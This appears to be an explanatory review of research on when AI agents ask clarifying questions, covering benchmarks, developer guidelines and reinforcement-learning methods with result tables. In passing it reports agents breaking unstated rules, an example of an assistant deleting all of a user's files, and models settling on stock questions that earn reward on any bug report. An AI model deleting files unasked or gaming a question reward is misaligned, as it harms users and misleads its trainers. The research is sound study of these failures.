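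Removing limits or technical terms from the prompt made the reports less useful for the original question, but the share of citations that supported their claims didn't fall significantly. A user could therefore get a well-sourced answer to a different question. In three of four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers by agents that hadn't noticed the gap. Stating an assumption therefore often failed to make up for the missing information, but it didn't necessarily cause the larger loss, since agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large.

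In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, two DeepSeek V4 models and GLM-5.3 on 48 computer tasks. They made each task's goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context is the information needed to do the work, such as which data source to use, and constraints are rules such as which files are off limits. The next table gives the percentage of runs in each condition. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate in which each run with a question gets the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task.

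| | Task finished | Rules kept | Both | Both, if users had replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

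A missing goal is hard to overlook, and the size of the estimated gain implies that agents asked about it in roughly a third of runs. When constraints were missing, they asked in only about one run in twenty. They finished as many tasks as usual but broke the unstated rules almost every time. This failure is partly built into the test, because no agent can follow a rule it hasn't seen. But missing constraints are also the hardest omission for a model to notice, because the request seems complete without them.

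How often an agent asked also depended on its harness, the software that manages a model's context and tools. Agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A developer may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

Models from different companies also differ in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on 100 sessions per model in which office tasks were missing information and the model had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions where they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's 50%, by which time an agent may have acted on a wrong guess.

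Asking becomes harder as more facts go missing. In one of two settings in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), GPT-5 gathered enough information 96% of the time when one fact was missing and 63% when four were. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 73% to 11%, and it averaged only 1.2 turns with four facts missing. GPT-5-mini sometimes asked too much as well as too little. Its over-questioning rate was 16% to 23%, compared with 4% to 8% for GPT-5.

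None of these are the newest models, and later ones may ask more.

### What developers' guidelines say

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such misunderstandings, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists a similar guideline-level default from an earlier version: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

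This advice fits the calculation above, since deleting files has a large *L*. But "as appropriate" doesn't set a threshold for asking, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 often went ahead without asking in the tests described here. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. A developer who wants an assistant to ask before every payment would do better to build in that requirement than to rely on general guidance.

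### Training with a simulated user

Most methods for training a model to ask follow a similar recipe.

1. The developer starts with a complete request.
2. A program removes some details and rewrites the rest so that it reads naturally.
3. A second model plays the user. It has the complete request but should reveal only what the first model asks about, a rule that *When and What to Ask* (2026) also applies.
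4. The first model asks its questions and then produces an answer.
5. A program or a judge model scores the attempt, for example by the share of hidden details recovered.
6. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

The developer needs no recordings of real conversations, because the complete request supplies both the user's replies and the marking scheme.

M R and colleagues applied this to image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details in each, and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by asking. The reward was the share of hidden details in the model's final description. The program ran 32 conversations for each request and subtracted their average reward from each conversation's reward. If the average conversation recovered 40% of the details, one that recovered 60% scored +0.2. Details the model could guess without asking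 appeared in most of the conversations, so they had little effect on these scores, which mainly rewarded better questions.

The simulated user answered one question per hidden detail. With these answers, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so the improvement came from asking rather than better guessing. But the trained models were poor at deciding when to stop asking. When they could choose, they usually asked fewer questions, and recovery fell by an average of 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the setting.

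M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered test with 76 people, who completed 456 rounds in all. In each round, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of an assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. A similarity score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
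| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Total words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People answered fewer questions and got results closer to the photograph, though the questions and answers were longer. This is the best evidence that training against a simulated user carries over to real people. But the gains in similarity are small in absolute terms, and the study did not establish that people were more satisfied. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas a person planning a trip may not yet know what they want. The assistant asked a question every turn until the person stopped, so the test doesn't show whether the model can tell when a question is needed.

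### CIGAsk: rewarding useful replies

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried to teach both what to ask and when. Their method, CIGAsk, adds up three rewards. In simplified notation,

$$R=F+0.3\sum_{\text{questions}}\log\frac{P_0(y\mid h,\text{reply})}{P_0(y\mid h)}+B$$

*F* measures how closely the final answer matches the right one, from 0 to 1. The middle term measures how much each reply helps. *P*₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the right answer *y*, with and without the user's reply to the question, and *h* is the conversation so far. *B* depends on whether the model asked when it should have:

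| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose a financial table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and a user who means 2019 asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" Without a reply from the user, the frozen copy gives the right figure a probability of 40%. If the model asks which period the user means and the user answers 2019, the probability might rise to 90%. The middle term would then be 0.3 × log(0.9/0.4), or 0.24. If the model asks for "more context" and the user just repeats the question, the probability stays at 40% and the term is zero. *B* would be +0.3 in both cases, so only the middle term and the final answer favour the better question.

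The copy has to be frozen, or the scoring would change as the model learned. When Li and colleagues instead scored replies with the model being trained, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% when they used the frozen copy.

The table gives results for versions of Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. The answer score is the average of *F*, and the other columns show how often the model asked.

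| | Answer score | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted always to ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Answer and useful replies | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer and *B* | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| All three (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

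Rewarding only right answers accounts for about half of the improvement over supervised tuning, even though the model trained that way seldom asked questions. *B* did the most to make the model ask. The middle term raised answer scores, but its exact contribution is uncertain because Li and colleagues trained each version only once. The full method scored about 0.70 with *B* set to 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3, which is lower than its score without *B*. This irregular pattern suggests that chance could account for several points.

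CIGAsk still asked many needless questions. It asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Because only about 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, around 60% of its clarifying questions were unnecessary. The same recipe did much better with Gemma-2-9B, which scored 0.774. That model asked for clarification on about 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones, so fewer than one in five of its clarifying questions were unnecessary. The starting model evidently matters, and a developer should measure needless questions separately from accuracy.

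Training the model to ask did not damage its ordinary question answering. The Qwen version scored slightly higher than the original model on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it had not been trained on, and it asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other.

### Asking about software problems

Asking a useful question about a bug means choosing among many gaps, some of which the user can't fill. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Clariti, to put questions to the user before a separate coding agent starts work. Running the coding agent after every attempt would have taken too much computation, so they rewarded the questions themselves. The reward is the average of four scores:

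- the share of questions not already answered in the report;
- the share that are specific to the problem and don't repeat one another;
- the share that the complete report can answer, as a stand-in for what the user knows;
- how much the kind of information requested seemed to affect success in their earlier analysis.

If a set of questions fails one check, it gets no credit for the later ones. The table shows results on 250 incomplete reports, with answers taken from the complete versions.

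| Who asks | Reports solved | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| Clariti, supervised tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Clariti, no score for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Clariti, no score for kind of information | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 41.6% | 0 |

Clariti did about as well as GPT-5, leading by only three reports out of 250. Its clearer advantage was needing 41% fewer questions. It closed 75% of the gap between incomplete and complete reports.

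Even so, only 37% of Clariti's questions were answerable from the complete report, about the same share as for GPT-5. The share could be higher with real users, if they know more than the report contains, or lower, if they can't find a detail that an expert had written down. More than 26% of Clariti's questions were about the error itself, compared with 10% for GPT-5, which may explain how Clariti did as well with fewer questions.

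### Why imitation was not enough

Supervised tuning on example conversations raised answer scores on PACIFIC, but the model never asked a question. Clariti asked questions after supervised tuning, but these questions barely raised the share of reports solved. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that supervised tuning could even lower scores. They used writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields and hid the recommended procedure and the required contents of the finished document. A model could ask up to five questions before GPT-4o wrote the document, and a judge then checked it against the hidden requirements.

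| | Before training | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.47 | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

In reinforcement learning, a question received a reward of 1 if the simulated user needed any of the hidden text to answer it, and 0 otherwise. For supervised tuning, a model with access to the hidden text wrote the example conversations. A model that learns to copy those questions is trained without the hidden text that prompted them, and gets no signal about whether a reply helped. This could explain supervised tuning's lower scores, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Supervised tuning may also work better on recordings of people. GPT-4o scored 0.57 after training on questions from real meetings, though with a preference-based method instead.

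Three people also compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained Qwen model and OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred Qwen's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20%; the rest were ties. For outlines of the finished document, they preferred Qwen's 50% of the time and o3-mini's 22%. Their instructions were to favour questions that would inspire ideas in a brainstorming session, which is different from finding out what the user had left out.

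Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for the quality of its questions. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) had a model score questions on whether they were relevant, clear and specific. On MultiWOZ 2.4, a set of conversations about tasks such as booking trains and restaurants, success rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, compared with 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers built their training conversations from MultiWOZ dialogues, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the material.

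### Bad questions and users who know too much

A model can easily learn to always ask, but on PACIFIC this scored even lower than never asking. Every needless question burdens the user, so training has to account for that burden. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks, distinguishes three faults: repeating a question, asking for something the task already states, and asking three or more questions for little improvement.

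A reward based only on whether the user can answer a question encourages the model to ask for information it already has. If a user reports that a build failed with exit code 1, they can easily answer "What exit code does the build return?" Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore first check whether a question asks for something already in the report. They also found that models settled on stock questions about versions and steps to reproduce, which earn a fair score on almost any bug report, so a second check lowers the score of questions that resemble those asked about other reports.

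One of the rewards that Cao and colleagues use gives the model +0.5 whenever the user's reply to its question changes its final answer. This favours questions that matter, but it would also reward the model when the reply turned a right answer into a wrong one, so it needs a separate check for correctness.

Simulated users can
introduce errors. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. In a check of eight conversations, the small model's reply matched the user's intention only once. For example, it gave the wrong period when the assistant asked for it. Good questions therefore received little or no reward. A 7-billion-parameter model replied correctly in all eight conversations, and training with it worked almost as well as training with GPT-4o.

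A simulated user can also know more than a real one. In Huang, Chen and colleagues' study, a teacher wants a mathematics plan for young children, and the trained model asks how to create a flexible lesson plan that adapts to the pupils. The simulated user can answer because it has the expert's hidden procedure, but a real teacher may have come to the assistant for that procedure. The reward does not distinguish questions about what users want from questions that ask them to do the work.

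Li and colleagues made their simulated user less forthcoming by instructing it to reveal only the one detail requested, never give the answer itself, and push back when a question was vague. Real people can also be impatient. M R and colleagues trained one version of their model with a simulated user who might stop replying at any point, hoping the model would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. When tested with impatient simulated users, that version recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with a patient user. The real participants answered a median of three questions per round.
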